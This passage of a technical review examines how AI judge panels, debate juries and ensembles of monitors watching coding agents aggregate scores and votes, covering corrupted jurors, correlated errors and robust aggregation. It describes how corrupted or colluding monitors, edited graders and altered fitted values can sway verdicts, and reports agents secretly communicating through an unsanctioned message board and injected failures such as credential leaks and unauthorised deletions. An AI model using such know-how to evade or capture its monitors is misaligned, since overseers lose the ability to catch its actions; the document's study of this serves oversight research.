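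Each type of panel was equally common, so following the majority would do no harm on average if right and wrong minorities gave way equally often. They did not in uniform panels, where minority judges with the true belief gave up a correct answer more often (25.8% of the time in panels of three and 16.5% in panels of seven) than those with the false belief adopted one (17.7% and 8.6%). The pattern reversed in mixed panels, where judges in a correct minority gave way 18.7% of the time in panels of three and 11.1% in panels of seven, while judges in a wrong minority adopted the correct answer 25.8% and 27.8% of the time. The reversal is statistically clear only with seven judges.

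Correct minorities were on average more confident than wrong ones, so a lack of confidence does not explain why they gave way. Carro and colleagues offer two explanations. Wrong positions may have been more persuasive, which would count against Irving and colleagues' claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie. Or the models may have held more firmly to the false beliefs in their instructions than to the true ones, in which case the result reflects the set-up more than persuasion. Once confidence is adjusted for, the difference between correct and wrong minorities in uniform panels could also be due to chance (p = .22).

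Conferring raised the accuracy of the mixed panels of seven from 58.3% to 64.3%. But accuracy had first fallen from 61.3% to 58.3% during the debate, possibly by chance, so the whole procedure gained only three points. The mixed panels also differed from the uniform ones in both models and personas, and either could account for the benefit. Carro and colleagues did not have mixed panels vote without conferring. Such a panel would be the model jury closest to Condorcet's assumptions and the best test of Voudouris's proposal.

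### Rhetoric that works on every juror

A jury of people from different backgrounds could still share the weaknesses of human judgement. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) measured how far rhetoric alone can move human judges. They generated debates about four detective stories, in which one side accused the culprit and the other accused an innocent suspect. They then rewrote one side's speeches to exploit one of four biases: attachment to the first information received (anchoring), preference for longer arguments, failure to notice fallacies, and trust in technical language. They did this sometimes for the side that was right and sometimes for the side that was wrong, to separate the effect of the rhetoric from the effect of being right.

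Each of the 369 participants judged one debate alone. The rewriting moved verdicts towards the side that used it by 8.6 percentage points (95% interval 2.9 to 14.2). The estimates for the four techniques ranged from 7.1 to 11.1 points, but there were too few participants to establish an effect for any one of them. The study included only rewritten debates that had moved at least one of six language models in the intended direction and none the other way, so a typical attempt at manipulation may have less effect. Manipulation tailored to the judge might have more, since these debaters followed fixed recipes and knew nothing about the individual judge.

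A vote would enlarge this effect, because all the jurors read the same speeches. If each of five independent jurors normally sides with the truth 55% of the time, their majority is right 59% of the time. If the lying side's rhetoric lowers each juror's chance of siding with the truth by 8.6 points, the majority is right only 43% of the time, a fall of 16 points. More jurors of the same kind would make the fall larger.

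The order of speeches may be another shared influence. Participants were right 63% of the time when the side accusing the culprit spoke first, and 41% when it spoke second. But every version of a story used the same order, with the culprit's accuser first in two stories and second in the other two, so part of the gap may be because two of the mysteries were easier. If the effect is real, an operator can stop it from pushing the whole jury one way by having half the jurors read the speeches in the opposite order. The other techniques are harder to neutralise, since the rhetoric is part of the argument.

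Recognising the manipulation might help jurors resist it. The 88 participants who correctly named the manipulated side chose it 48% of the time, compared with 63% for the others. They made up 30% of those who could have noticed, so a jury of five would usually include at least one, who could warn the rest if the jurors conferred. The evidence that recognition helps is weak, though, because participants named the side after giving their verdict, and people may be readier to call a side manipulative once they have decided against it. In the experiments by Carro and colleagues, conferring made people more confident but no more accurate.

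### Corrupted jurors and trained debaters

Neither study included a juror who was trying to produce a wrong verdict. If honest jurors always recognised the truth, an attacker would have to corrupt three of five. Real jurors make mistakes, so corrupting fewer can be enough. With five independent jurors who are each right 60% of the time, the majority is right 68% of the time. If one of them always votes for the lie, at least three of the other four have to be right, which happens 48% of the time. With two corrupted jurors, the majority is right 22% of the time. If the honest jurors are each right 90% of the time, the majority is still right 95% of the time with one corrupted juror.

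Weighting votes by confidence helps the attacker further. If a program adds up the jurors' stated confidence for each side, a corrupted juror who always reports 100 outweighs two honest jurors whose confidence totals less than 100. Weights based on a juror's past accuracy would be harder to inflate. If the jurors confer, a corrupted one can also try to persuade the others. The model judges in a majority seldom changed their answers, which is mildly reassuring, but the judges who disagreed with them had no training in persuasion.

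Colluding jurors may also leave a misleading record, because a captured jury can be unanimous. *When consensus acquits* discusses a rule of the Sanhedrin, the high court in ancient Jewish law, which acquitted a defendant when every judge voted to convict. If jurors judge independently, as the standard theory assumes, each further vote to convict makes guilt more likely, but this reasoning fails where someone could have captured the court. For a debate jury, unanimity is a warning sign if the jurors are known to be mediocre. Five independent jurors who are each right 60% of the time agree unanimously in only about 9% of cases, so if a jury of that quality nearly always agrees, something other than the truth is influencing its jurors in the same direction.

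An attacker who chooses the jurors can decide the verdict even when every juror votes sincerely and the program counts the votes correctly. In the forced-consensus experiment, three-judge panels with a true-belief majority were right 92.6% of the time before they conferred. The average across these panels and those with a false-belief majority was 49.0%, which implies about 5% for the latter. The two types of panel differed only in one judge's belief.

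The debaters in both studies argued for positions the researchers assigned, and were not trained against the people or models that judged them. The measured accuracies therefore describe ordinary debates, whereas Voudouris's argument concerns the most damaging claims a debater could learn to make. Training against a jury with fixed members would also give a policy a fixed target, so it could lead to the judge hacking that Kenton and colleagues expect from unrestricted debate training. If the reward is the share of jurors convinced, an argument that exploits one juror's quirk earns a fifth of the reward before a jury of five, while one that exploits a weakness they all share earns all of it, so training would favour the errors that voting cannot remove. Researchers could measure this by training one policy against a single judge and another against a jury, then having jurors not used in training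 decide the final debates.

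## A panel of judges whose scores are averaged

A jury choosing between two answers can count votes, but three judges rating an answer from 1 to 5 often give three different scores, leaving no majority. *Replacing Judges with Juries* (Verga, Hofstätter and colleagues, 2024) replaced a single large judge, GPT-4, with three smaller models from different companies. It took a majority vote when the judges marked answers right or wrong, and averaged their scores when they used a scale. On three sets of factual questions, the panel agreed with human graders more closely than GPT-4 did, at less than a seventh of the cost.

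Averaging gives every judge the same influence, including one whose score is nonsense. If three judges score an answer 4, 4 and 0, the mean is 2.67, although no judge gave it a middling score. The median, the middle score when they are sorted, is 4. Acharya and colleagues build on this difference in RoPoLL (Robust Panel of LLM Judges), which changes only the aggregation step, replacing the mean with the geometric median.

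### Corruption without an attacker

RoPoLL models judge failure using the contamination model that Peter Huber introduced in 1964 in robust statistics, the study of estimates that remain reliable when some of the data is bad. Each judge i has a contamination rate αᵢ. With probability 1 − αᵢ, the judge's score is noisy but right on average. With probability αᵢ, it comes from some other distribution, about which the model assumes nothing. The same judge can therefore work on one answer and fail on the next, and the operator sees only the scores.

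Bad scores may also arise without an attacker. A judge may give nearly everything top marks, or the parser may turn a malformed reply into zeros. Such parser failures averaged 3.4% on the worst of the three benchmarks that Acharya and colleagues used, 0.6% on another, and zero on the third. The smallest judge's 33% failure rate comes from only 100 samples. *LLM-As-a-Judge Evaluations*, from AICET, a research centre at the National University of Singapore, reports that about 9.7% of judge outputs were malformed or missing, and that majority voting was highly sensitive to this.

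Even rare failures can greatly distort a mean. Suppose three judges each give 8 out of 10 to a sound code change, the threshold for merging is 7, and each judge's score independently turns into a zero 3.4% of the time. A single zero lowers the mean to 5.33, so the program refuses 9.9% of sound changes. If the program used the median instead, it would refuse a sound change only when at least two judges failed together, which happens 0.34% of the time. But if the failures have a common cause, such as a language that none of the judges handles well, all three may fail at once, and the program could then refuse up to 3.4% of sound changes even with the median.

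A parser can report that it found no score, so the operator doesn't have to enter a zero. But dropping the reply from a panel of three leaves two scores, whose median is their mean, so the panel has no protection against a second bad score. It is safer to query the failed judge again.

### How far one judge can move the mean

Write y for the correct score, N for the number of judges and μᵢ for the average score that judge i gives when corrupted. On average, the panel's mean is then wrong by

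(1/N) Σ αᵢ(μᵢ − y), summed over all the judges.

Acharya and colleagues derive their claim of unbounded bias from this formula, and they state in their workshop abstract that a single corrupted judge is enough. They prove it by placing the corrupted score as far away as necessary. A judge corrupted 10% of the time has to report a score 90 points too high when corrupted to shift the mean of nine judges by one point on average.

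No such score exists on the paper's own scale, which runs from 0 to K. On that scale, one corrupted judge among N can move the mean by at most K/N. With three judges and a top score of 4, the limit is 1.33, which the scores 4, 4 and 0 reach. With 13 judges, it is 0.31. A weaker claim does hold on a bounded scale, namely that a fixed share of corrupted judges does as much harm in a large panel as in a small one. If a tenth of the judges report 0 when the correct score is K, the mean is K/10 too low, whether the panel has 10 members or 1,000.

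The claim that there is no bound applies when nothing enforces the scale. The paper's definition lets the parser return any number, and on one benchmark with a scale from 0 to 4, the judges' recorded scores go as low as −1. A program that rejects numbers outside the scale restores the K/N limit with almost no overhead.

### The geometric median

If each judge rates several attributes, the scores form a point, such as (4, 2) for a correctness of 4 and a clarity of 2. The geometric median is the point with the smallest total distance to all the judges' points. With only one attribute, it is the ordinary median. *On the Strategyproofness of the Geometric Median* (El-Mhamdi, Farhadkhani and colleagues, 2021) describes it as a balance of forces. Each judge pulls the result towards its own point with the same force, however far away that point is, and the result settles where the forces cancel.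 Under the mean, the pull grows with distance, so a more extreme score has more influence.

No formula gives the geometric median directly, so RoPoLL computes it in steps, using a method that Weiszfeld published in 1937. It starts from the mean, weights each judge's score by one divided by its distance from the current estimate, and takes the weighted average as the new estimate. It repeats this until the estimate stops changing. For scores of 4, 4 and 0, the first estimate is 2.67. The two scores of 4 are 1.33 away and get a weight of 0.75 each, while the 0 is 2.67 away and gets 0.375. The weighted average is 3.2, and the next rounds give 3.56, 3.76 and 3.88, approaching 4. A small minimum distance prevents division by zero when the estimate lands on a judge's score. The calculation takes microseconds and, unlike trimming extreme scores before averaging, doesn't require guessing how many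 judges are corrupted.

If all but a fraction α of the judges' points lie within a distance r of the correct point, the geometric median is guaranteed to lie within r(1 − α)/√(1 − 2α) of it, wherever the other points are. With one corrupted judge in three, this bound is 1.15r. At 45% corruption it is 1.74r, and it grows without limit as α approaches one half. Adding judges does not shrink the bound, because the bound depends on how widely the honest judges' points scatter. According to the workshop abstract, the error does shrink as the panel grows, but the full paper describes that earlier result as incorrect.

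A corrupted minority cannot move the geometric median to any point it chooses, but it can still gain by lying. El-Mhamdi and colleagues show that when there are several attributes, a voter can sometimes bring the result closer to the one they prefer by reporting a different preference. Depending on the other votes, the lie can bring it closer by an arbitrarily large factor. When the median is used with one attribute and an odd number of voters, no voter can gain this way.

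### Scores that are odd only in combination

A simpler rule takes the median of each attribute separately. Acharya and colleagues object that this rule misses a judge whose individual scores look normal but whose combination of scores does not. In their example, the correct scores are (2.5, 2.5), three honest judges report scores close to these, and a corrupted judge reports (0, 5). The separate medians also stay near 2.5, so the example does not show a difference between the two rules.

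Taking the median of each attribute separately can give a different result from the geometric median when the honest judges disagree. Suppose the correct point is (2, 2), two honest judges report (1, 3) and (3, 1), and a corrupted judge reports (3, 3). Each of the corrupted judge's scores matches one from an honest judge, but no honest judge rates both attributes that highly. The separate medians give (3, 3), the same as the corrupted judge's report. The geometric median is closer to the correct point at (2.58, 2.58), and the mean is closer still at (2.33, 2.33). If the corrupted judge instead reports (4, 4), the geometric median and the separate medians do not move, while the mean rises to (2.67, 2.67). In this example, the geometric median is more accurate than the mean only when the corrupted scores are extreme.

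### Thirteen judges and four kinds of corruption

To test the rules, Acharya and colleagues collected scores from 13 open-weight judges, with 4 to 675 billion parameters, on three benchmarks. HelpSteer 2 has human ratings from 0 to 4 on five attributes, and UltraFeedback has GPT-4's ratings from 1 to 5 on four attributes. HelpSteer 3 has human preferences between two answers, expressed as one number from −4 to 4. The researchers used 1,000 samples from each of the first two benchmarks and, according to the workshop version, 100 from the third.

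They formed panels of three from the 13 judges, then replaced up to 50% of each judge's scores with bad ones. They compared the results with the benchmark's ratings using root mean square error, which gives large errors extra weight.

| Corruption | What replaces the judge's score | Mean compared with geometric median |
|---|---|---|
| Zeros | 0 on every attribute | Errors within 0.3 of each other |
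| Inverted | K minus the correct score | Errors within 0.3 of each other |
| Random extremes | 0 or K on each attribute, at random | Mean worse at every rate from 10% up |
| Far outliers | The correct score plus 10 plus a random number that is sometimes enormous | Mean's error 10 to 1,000 times larger |

Only the far outliers need an unbounded scale, and they produce the largest errors. On HelpSteer 2, with 40% corruption, the mean's error was about 4,951 and the geometric median's was about 9.2. Neither result is usable, since any guess between 0 and 4 would have had a smaller error than either. Checking that scores were in range would have helped more than a better aggregation rule.

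The paper attributes the near tie on zeros and inverted scores to corrupted scores that happen to fall in the middle of the scale, where they would not shift the mean, but zero is the bottom of the 0 to 4 scale. A likelier reason is that the median is either exactly right or completely wrong. Suppose three otherwise perfect judges each report 0 with probability r. The median is correct if at most one fails and 0 if two or more do, whereas each failure lowers the mean by a third of the correct score. The median has the lower root mean square error only when r is below one sixth. When r is 30%, the median's error is 46% of the correct score, and the mean's is 40%.

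When a decision depends on a threshold, how often the score lands on the wrong side matters more than its average error. In the merge example with three judges, if each judge returned a zero 30% of the time, using the mean would reject 66% of sound changes and using the median would reject 22%. An operator who chooses a rule by its average error could therefore pick the one that leads to more wrong decisions.

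### Three small judges against one large one

The best-known result compares three judges totalling 38 billion parameters with Mistral-Large-3, a single judge of 675 billion. On HelpSteer 2, with random extremes at a 30% rate, the large judge's error was 1.55. The small panel's error was about 1.45 with a plain mean and 1.18 with RoPoLL. Going from one large judge to three small ones removed 0.10 of the error, and replacing the mean with RoPoLL removed another 0.27. But Acharya and colleagues corrupted the large judge at the same rate, and a lone judge has no other scores to offset its bad ones. The comparison shows the value of having three judges when any of them may fail, but it is little evidence of whether three small judges would beat a large one that works.

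With three judges, the median can withstand only one corrupted score. If two judges report 0 and one reports 4, the median is 0. When each judge fails independently 30% of the time, two or more of the three fail on 22% of samples, and when each fails 50% of the time, two or more fail on half of samples. The median's breakdown point of one half therefore does not mean that a panel of three can cope with any corruption rate below 50%.

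### When the mean is better

When no scores were corrupted, the geometric median's error was typically 0.9% higher than the mean's, and up to 6.4% higher, across the panels and benchmarks. Averaging is the best method when errors are normally distributed around the correct score, because errors in opposite directions cancel.

Acharya and colleagues checked this by replacing judges' scores with the benchmark's own rating plus random noise with a standard deviation of 0.8. The mean did slightly better than the other rules. All the rules became more accurate as they replaced more scores, which suggests that the judges' original scores were less accurate than the replacements.

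The choice between mean and median hardly matters when the judges agree. *Evaluating Multimodal LLMs for Inpatient Diagnosis* (2026) used three models to score other models' diagnoses and kept the mean, because the judges agreed so closely that the median offered no clear advantage. But the panel was consistently stricter than human experts. Neither the mean nor the median corrects for that, so the researchers calibrated the panel's scores against 300 expert scores.

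The choice of judges can introduce such a bias. Acharya and colleagues tested three Claude models for comparison on UltraFeedback. All three scored truthfulness 0.5 to 0.8 points below the reference, while several smaller models scored it above the reference. A panel of the three Claude models would score too low under either rule. In a mixed panel, the errors could partly cancel in the mean. The reference ratings came from GPT-4, so the differences are disagreements with GPT-4 and not necessarily mistakes.

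### How many judges a panel is worth

Correlation between judges limits how much averaging can reduce noise, even when no judge is compromised. The formula that Kohli applied to votes also gives the effective size of a panel whose scores are averaged. If N judges have the same variance σ² and each pair has correlation γ, the variance of their mean is σ²(1 + (N − 1)γ)/N, the same as for N/(1 + (N − 1)γ) independent judges. At a correlation of 0.5, three judges are equivalent to 1.5 independent ones and nine to 1.8, and adding more judges never raises the figure above two.

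Acharya and colleagues describe correlations of 0.3 to 0.7 as typical, and measured averages of 0.49 on both HelpSteer benchmarks and 0.71 on UltraFeedback. They use panels of three because of these correlations. In their tests, the error fell sharply from one judge to three, and adding a fourth made little further difference.

These correlations overstate the problem because they compare the judges' raw scores. Two flawless judges would give high scores to the same good answers and low scores to the same bad ones, so their correlation would be 1 and the formula would count them as one judge. The formula should use the correlation between judges' errors. A second measurement comes closer to this by recording whether each judge's scores were near the reference on the same samples. It gave correlations of 0.45 to 0.53, so three judges still count as about 1.5.

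Studies that measure errors directly also find small effective panel sizes. *SynthAVE* (2026) used 21 combinations of model and prompt to check product data. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.36, which makes the panel equivalent to 2.6 independent votes. The correlation was 0.53 within a model family and 0.34 across families, so adding a judge from a new family helps more than adding a new prompt for a model already on the panel. The panel still outperformed each of its members.

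How much a panel is worth also depends on what it is for. *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (Li, Yu and Li, 2026) found that 32 judges counted as only 2.0 to 2.2 votes on whether a label was right, but were worth 2.3 to 3.8 people for estimating how human opinion divides between the possible labels. Choosing the most accurate individual judges did not produce the best panels. In panels of five or seven, replacing at most two of the strongest judges with weaker ones that gave less similar answers raised accuracy by 0.1 to 1.1 percentage points and the paper's measure of diversity by 25 to 56%.

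These effective sizes don't measure protection against corruption. Three judges may be enough for an operator concerned only with noise, but an operator who expects attacks has a reason to pay for five. All the judges in RoPoLL share one set of scoring instructions, so anyone who alters the instructions can bias every score, however large the panel is.

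## Several monitors watching one coding agent

A panel that grades answers can just give a score, but monitors watching a coding agent have to decide whether to raise an alarm. Apollo Research's July 2026 study tested 16 models as monitors on 2,904 trajectories, the full records of an agent's sessions. The models graded finished sessions, so they could pick out the worst ones for people to review but could not block the agent's actions.

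The sessions were real, but an editing model inserted a failure of a chosen severity into each one, and a filter removed sessions that no longer looked plausible. There were five kinds of failure: exposed credentials, ignored instructions, exposed personal data, unauthorised deletions and a broad class of security problems. Each monitor read the whole session with a scoring guide for the relevant kind. It was not given the failure's location or intended severity, but being given the kind of failure made the task easier than open-ended monitoring.

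### Labels made by other models

To measure the monitors, Apollo Research needed a reference severity for every session. The editing model did not always hit its target severity, so a separate pipeline of several models scored each session, then reviewed and corrected the score. These models could see the details of the inserted failure. The researchers adjusted the pipeline until it matched their own judgement in 99 of 100 cases they checked by hand.

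The reference is therefore the output of another aggregation step, and a monitor scores well by agreeing with it. If the pipeline and the monitors underrate the same kind of harm, their shared error counts as accuracy. The hand check makes this less likely for common cases but reveals little about the most severe ones, because a random sample of 100 sessions would include only one or two of the 45 with a severity of 10. Apollo Research notes a related problem in a follow-up on how to write monitors' prompts. Removing the scoring guide from the prompt makes a monitor agree less with the reference, as expected, because the same guide helped produce the reference.

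### What a second monitor buys

The study reports rank correlation and mean absolute error. Rank correlation shows how well a monitor orders the sessions, which is enough for finding the worst fifty. Mean absolute error is the average distance, in points, between a monitor's scores and the reference scores, which matters when a fixed score triggers an alarm.

Claude Opus 4.8 had the best rank correlation of any single monitor, 0.90, at $0.42 per session. Adding GPT-5.5 raised it to 0.91, and adding Gemini 3.1 Pro as well raised it to 0.92, at $0.89 per session for all three. On the second measure, average error, GPT-5.5 was the best single monitor at 0.90 points, and the best trio reached 0.82. These gains are small, and they are probably overstated because Apollo Research chose the best combinations using the same sessions on which it scored them. Grading 10,000 sessions would cost $8,900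 with the $0.89 trio and $440 with a pair of cheap models, Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5.4 Nano. Averages of two cheap models often beat a single run of an expensive one.

Running the same model again helped much less than adding a different one. Two of the sessions show why, with GPT-5.5 closest to the reference severity in one and furthest from it in the other. In the case described earlier, where an agent ran a full production pipeline when its task was to fix a bug, the reference was 8. GPT-5.5 gave 7, Gemini 3.1 Pro gave 6 and Opus 4.8 gave 5. In the other session, an agent committed a website token to a configuration file after correctly noting that such tokens are public by design. The reference was 2, and GPT-5.5 gave 7, Gemini 3.1 Pro gave 1 and Opus 4.8 gave 3.

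GPT-5.5 rated both sessions 7, so no threshold lets it catch the first (the production run) without a false alarm on the second (the token). The three models' average rating is 6 for the first session and 3.7 for the second, so a threshold of 4, 5 or 6 separates them. With a threshold of 7, both the average and a majority vote miss the production run. Letting any single monitor raise the alarm at that threshold catches it, but also raises a false alarm over the token.

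### Graders that read other graders

Apollo Research recommends combining an ensemble with meta-graders where accuracy matters most, but it gives no results for them. A meta-grader is a model that reads other graders' verdicts and produces its own. The survey *Meta-Judging with Large Language Models* (2026) describes such models as able to detect flawed reasoning and systematic bias in the judgements they read.

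A meta-grader can use information that an average ignores. On the production run, Claude Sonnet 4.6 correctly identified the violation but scored it 2, on the grounds that the fix worked and the system was internal. An average includes only the 2, while a meta-grader could read the explanation and reject the reasons for the low score, though it could also be persuaded by them. The average length of an explanation ranged from 1,100 to 2,800 characters depending on the monitor, and length had almost no relation to the quality of the scores, so a meta-grader biased towards long text would favour some monitors for no good reason.

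The evidence from other fields is thin. *LeMAJ (Legal LLM-as-a-Judge)* (2025) compared ways of combining models that label parts of legal answers, including a majority vote and a final model that revised the labels. The best method scored 0.852. It applied a red label if any one of three judges gave one, and otherwise used the majority label.

A meta-grader and whatever turns the grades into action are both decisive steps. In Apollo Research's monitoring product, the stages that can block a command before it runs read a single whole number from a grader. Editing a grader creates a new version, and anything set up to run that grader by its ID switches to the new version automatically. The old versions remain on record, so an operator can later trace which one produced a score, but by then a single edit may have changed many decisions.

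### Any flag, a majority or all three

Suppose three monitors each miss 20% of bad actions and wrongly flag 5% of good ones, and their errors are independent. The last two columns of the table show what happens if one of the three is corrupted.

| Rule for stopping an action | Bad actions missed | Good actions stopped | Bad actions missed if one monitor never flags | Good actions stopped if one monitor always flags |
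|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any flag stops | 0.8% | 14.3% | 4% | 100% |
| Majority must flag | 10.4% | 0.7% | 36% | 9.8% |
| All must flag | 48.8% | 0.01% | 100% | 0.25% |

A bad action gets past the any-flag rule only if all three monitors miss it, which has a probability of 0.2³, or 0.8%. It gets past a majority vote if at least two miss it, which has a probability of 3 × 0.2² × 0.8 + 0.2³, or 10.4%.

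Which rule is better depends on how rare bad actions are and how much harm they do. If 10 of 1,000 actions are bad, the any-flag rule catches 9.9 of them on average and stops 141 good ones. The majority rule catches 9.0 and stops 7 good ones. Each additional bad action caught comes with about 140 more false stops. That may be acceptable if it prevents the deletion of a production database, but someone who sees fourteen false alarms for every real one may start dismissing alarms without reading them.

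False stops also add up over a session. Apollo Research reports that its product catches 93% of high-severity failures and flags fewer than 1% of harmless tool calls, the commands an agent issues. If the rate were exactly 1% and errors were independent, a session of 100 harmless calls would have a 63% chance of at least one false stop.

With one silent monitor, the any-flag rule misses 4% of bad actions, fewer than a majority vote of three honest monitors misses. Its weakness, as in the merge example, is that a single monitor can block acceptable actions by flagging them. *The End of Code Review* (2026) proposes that several independent agents review each code change and reach consensus before sign-off. If consensus means that all must approve, this design has the same weakness.

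Two corrupted monitors control a majority, and keeping monitors apart may not stop them from coordinating. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated OpenAI agents had communicated through an unsanctioned message board. Those agents were under test and were not serving as monitors.

### How far the errors coincide

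If the three monitors make identical errors, every rule in the table misses 20% of bad actions and stops 5% of good ones, so the operator pays for three monitors and gets the accuracy of one. Real models' errors fall somewhere between identical and independent.

One way to measure the overlap is to count how often two models give the same wrong answer when both are wrong. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* reports 60% for 71 models on one set of multiple-choice questions, where random choice among the wrong answers would give 33%. On another set, with 349 models, the figure was 42%, against 12.7% for random choice. But a monitor that only decides whether to flag an action has only one possible wrong answer for each action, so it matters more whether monitors err on the same actions.

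*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* uses a broader measure, called CAPA:

CAPA = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

Chance agreement is how often two independent models of the same accuracy would agree. CAPA corrects for it because two independent models that are each right 90% of the time are both right on 81% of questions. The study used CAPA scores for 130 models and found that more capable models make more similar mistakes.

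In a second experiment in that study, nine judge models marked the written answers of 39 models without an answer key. All nine gave higher marks to models similar to themselves, even after adjustment for accuracy. A large Qwen judge marked a small Qwen model as right 71% of the time and a Llama model as right 67% of the time, although the Llama model did better on multiple-choice versions of the questions, with 51% right compared with 41%. A monitor that resembles the coding agent may similarly accept the agent's mistakes because it would have made them itself.

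The newest measurements of shared errors come from *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026), in which GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 chose the better of two responses. On 400 pairs, each model was right 91 to 93% of the time, but their errors had an average correlation of 0.56, and they erred together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. On 300 pairs about safety, the correlation was 0.60, and the majority vote was right 68% of the time, slightly less often than the average single model (71%).

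Correlation of this size would remove most of the any-flag rule's advantage. Suppose the three monitors in the table act as a single monitor 56% of the time and independently the rest of the time, so that each pair has a correlation of 0.56. The any-flag rule then misses 11.6% of bad actions instead of 0.8%, and the majority rule misses 15.8% instead of 10.4%. Other patterns of shared error with the same correlation would give somewhat different figures.

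### Different vendors, different strengths

The scores in the coding-agent study support buying monitors from different vendors to avoid shared errors. Apollo Research found that the models' deviations from the reference had correlations of up to 0.78 among Claude models and 0.76 between GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5, though the Gemini models showed no such family pattern. All the best ensembles combined models from different vendors.

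Other studies find less benefit from mixing vendors. Hossain and colleagues measured an average error correlation of 0.42 between leading models from different vendors and 0.40 among three Gemini models. In Kohli's panel, the three most correlated pairs were all made up of judges from different vendors. Keeping only the best judge from each of the seven families reduced the panel from the equivalent of 2.18 independent votes to 1.93, because the best judges tended to fail on the same hard cases.

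Combining strong and weak models reduced the overlap much more. Hossain and colleagues found a correlation of only 0.07 between leading models and small open-weight ones. Adding five small judges to six leading ones raised the majority's accuracy from 90.0% to 91.5% on the first benchmark and from 67.3% to 71.3% on the safety pairs. Some of this gain may come from avoiding ties, which the researchers counted as errors and which can't occur with an odd number of judges. Weak judges can make a panel more independent, but they also make more errors. On the first benchmark, GPT, Claude and Grok alone reached 93.3%, higher than the larger panel.

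How much the overlap matters for code depends on the aggregation rule. *Ensembling Large Language Models for Code Vulnerability Detection* (2025) reports that models often miss vulnerabilities that others find, which favours the any-flag rule, since one detection is enough. *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) describes a "popularity trap" in which models with similar training vote for the same plausible but wrong code. Both can be true, because models may detect different flaws but still favour some of the same wrong solutions, which a majority vote would then choose.

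### A veto for agreeable judges

A majority vote also fails when most judges approve nearly everything. Jain, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) studied this in *Beyond Consensus*, using 366 faulty Python programs by high-school students. Fourteen models wrote feedback on the programs, and the same fourteen judged whether each piece of feedback was valid. Human experts labelled the feedback from six of the models. Most judges recognised over 96% of the valid feedback but caught less than 25% of the invalid feedback. Their overall accuracy still looked high because only about 7.5% of the feedback was invalid.

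A majority vote caught 19.2% of the invalid feedback. Jain and colleagues then tried a minority veto, which rejects feedback when at least four of the fourteen judges object. This caught 30.9% of the invalid feedback, still less than a third, and accepted 95.5% of the valid feedback. Out of 1,000 items, the veto would reject 23 of the 75 invalid ones and 42 of the 925 valid ones.

Shared errors help explain why the veto does not catch more invalid feedback. If each judge independently caught 25% of it, four or more would object to 48% of it, and a majority vote would reject only about 4%. The actual veto caught less than 48% and the actual majority vote caught more than 4%, as expected if the judges mostly object to the same obvious mistakes. Requiring fewer objections for a veto does not help with mistakes that no judge notices.

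The number four came from the human labels, so an operator needs labelled cases to choose it, and the best number could differ for another task or set of judges. The veto treats a missing reply as no objection, which made it far less sensitive than the majority vote to missing or unusable outputs. But as with any rule that lets reviewers block, an attacker who can crash judges can remove their vetoes.

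Jain and colleagues used the labelled data to measure each judge's tendency to approve and corrected for it, which gave better estimates of how often each model's feedback was valid. The largest error fell from 2.8 percentage points with the veto to 1.2. These estimates help in choosing a model, but they do not identify which individual pieces of feedback are wrong, which a monitor has to do.

### Voting that accounts for who agrees with whom

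A vote count ignores which monitors cast the votes. Suppose two monitors jointly flag 4% of good actions, because an unusual coding style triggers both, but jointly flag only 2% of bad ones, because they usually detect different faults. A flag from both then halves the odds that an action is bad, yet if they are two of three monitors deciding by majority, their votes still block it.

Balasubramanian, Podkopaev and Kasiviswanathan (2026), in *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models*, build such patterns into the vote. Ising models come from physics, where they describe magnets whose neighbouring parts influence each other. Let Jᵢ be 1 if monitor i flags an action and 0 if it does not. For bad actions, the probability of a set of votes is proportional to

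exp(Σ hᵢJᵢ + Σ WᵢₖJᵢJₖ),

where the first sum is over monitors and the second over pairs. The number hᵢ reflects how readily monitor i flags, and Wᵢₖ, the coupling, how strongly two monitors tend to flag together. Good actions have their own values of h and W. Comparing the two probabilities gives the log-odds that the action is bad:

b + Σ aᵢJᵢ + Σ cᵢₖJᵢJₖ.

Here b is a constant that includes how common bad actions are, and aᵢ and cᵢₖ are the differences between the bad-action and good-action values of h and W. If the couplings are the same for both kinds of action, the pair terms cancel and leave an ordinary weighted vote. Otherwise, the result also depends on which monitors agreed. Balasubramanian and colleagues prove that a rule that assumes independence can keep making errors however many judges vote, even when each judge is better than chance. In those cases, the best rule's error rate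 approaches zero as the number of judges grows.

The method doesn't need correct labels to learn from. It starts with a guessed label for each case, fits the model to those labels, uses the model to improve them, and repeats. Balasubramanian and colleagues presented results with ten judges at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026. The full model was right 91.2% of the time on whether a text is relevant to a question, compared with 82.0% for a vote that assumes the judges are independent. The figures were 79.2% and 69.4% on toxic comments, and 80.1% and 73.7% on the accuracy of summaries. The version with equal couplings did slightly better on summaries, at 80.6%.

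These gains are large, but in other studies, accounting for correlation did not reliably help. Kohli tried one correlation-based weighting that closed 20.6% of the gap to an independent panel on one dataset but did worse than a plain majority on another. Hossain and colleagues tested two ways of discounting agreement between judges with shared weaknesses when deciding which majority verdicts to trust. On eight sets of factual claims, neither beat a plain majority. The methods differ, so the results do not directly contradict each other. None of the studies tested monitors of coding agents.

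The full model also requires estimating many values. Ten judges form 45 pairs, so it needs 110 values of h and W. Balasubramanian and colleagues used 1,000 to 3,000 cases per task to fit their six-judge version. An operator whose agents or monitors change every few weeks may not collect enough cases before the next change. Anyone who can alter the fitted values can change verdicts without corrupting a monitor.

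No rule that uses only the monitors' votes can identify a bad action that none of them flagged. In Kohli's test, all nine judges were wrong on 51 of 1,000 cases.

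## A model that merges other models' answers

Unlike a vote, a model that reads the members' answers can weigh their reasons, as a meta-grader does. The model can also combine answers that can't be tallied, such as plans or explanations.

The best-known design of this kind is the mixture of agents, which Wang, Wang and colleagues introduced in *Mixture-of-Agents Enhances Large Language Model Capabilities* (2024). It arranges models in layers. The models in the first layer, the proposers, answer the question independently. Each model in the next layer receives the question and all these answers, then writes a new answer. Any further layers repeat this step. A single model at the end reads the last layer's answers and writes the final one. This model is told that some of the answers may be biased or wrong and that it should improve on them instead of copying them.

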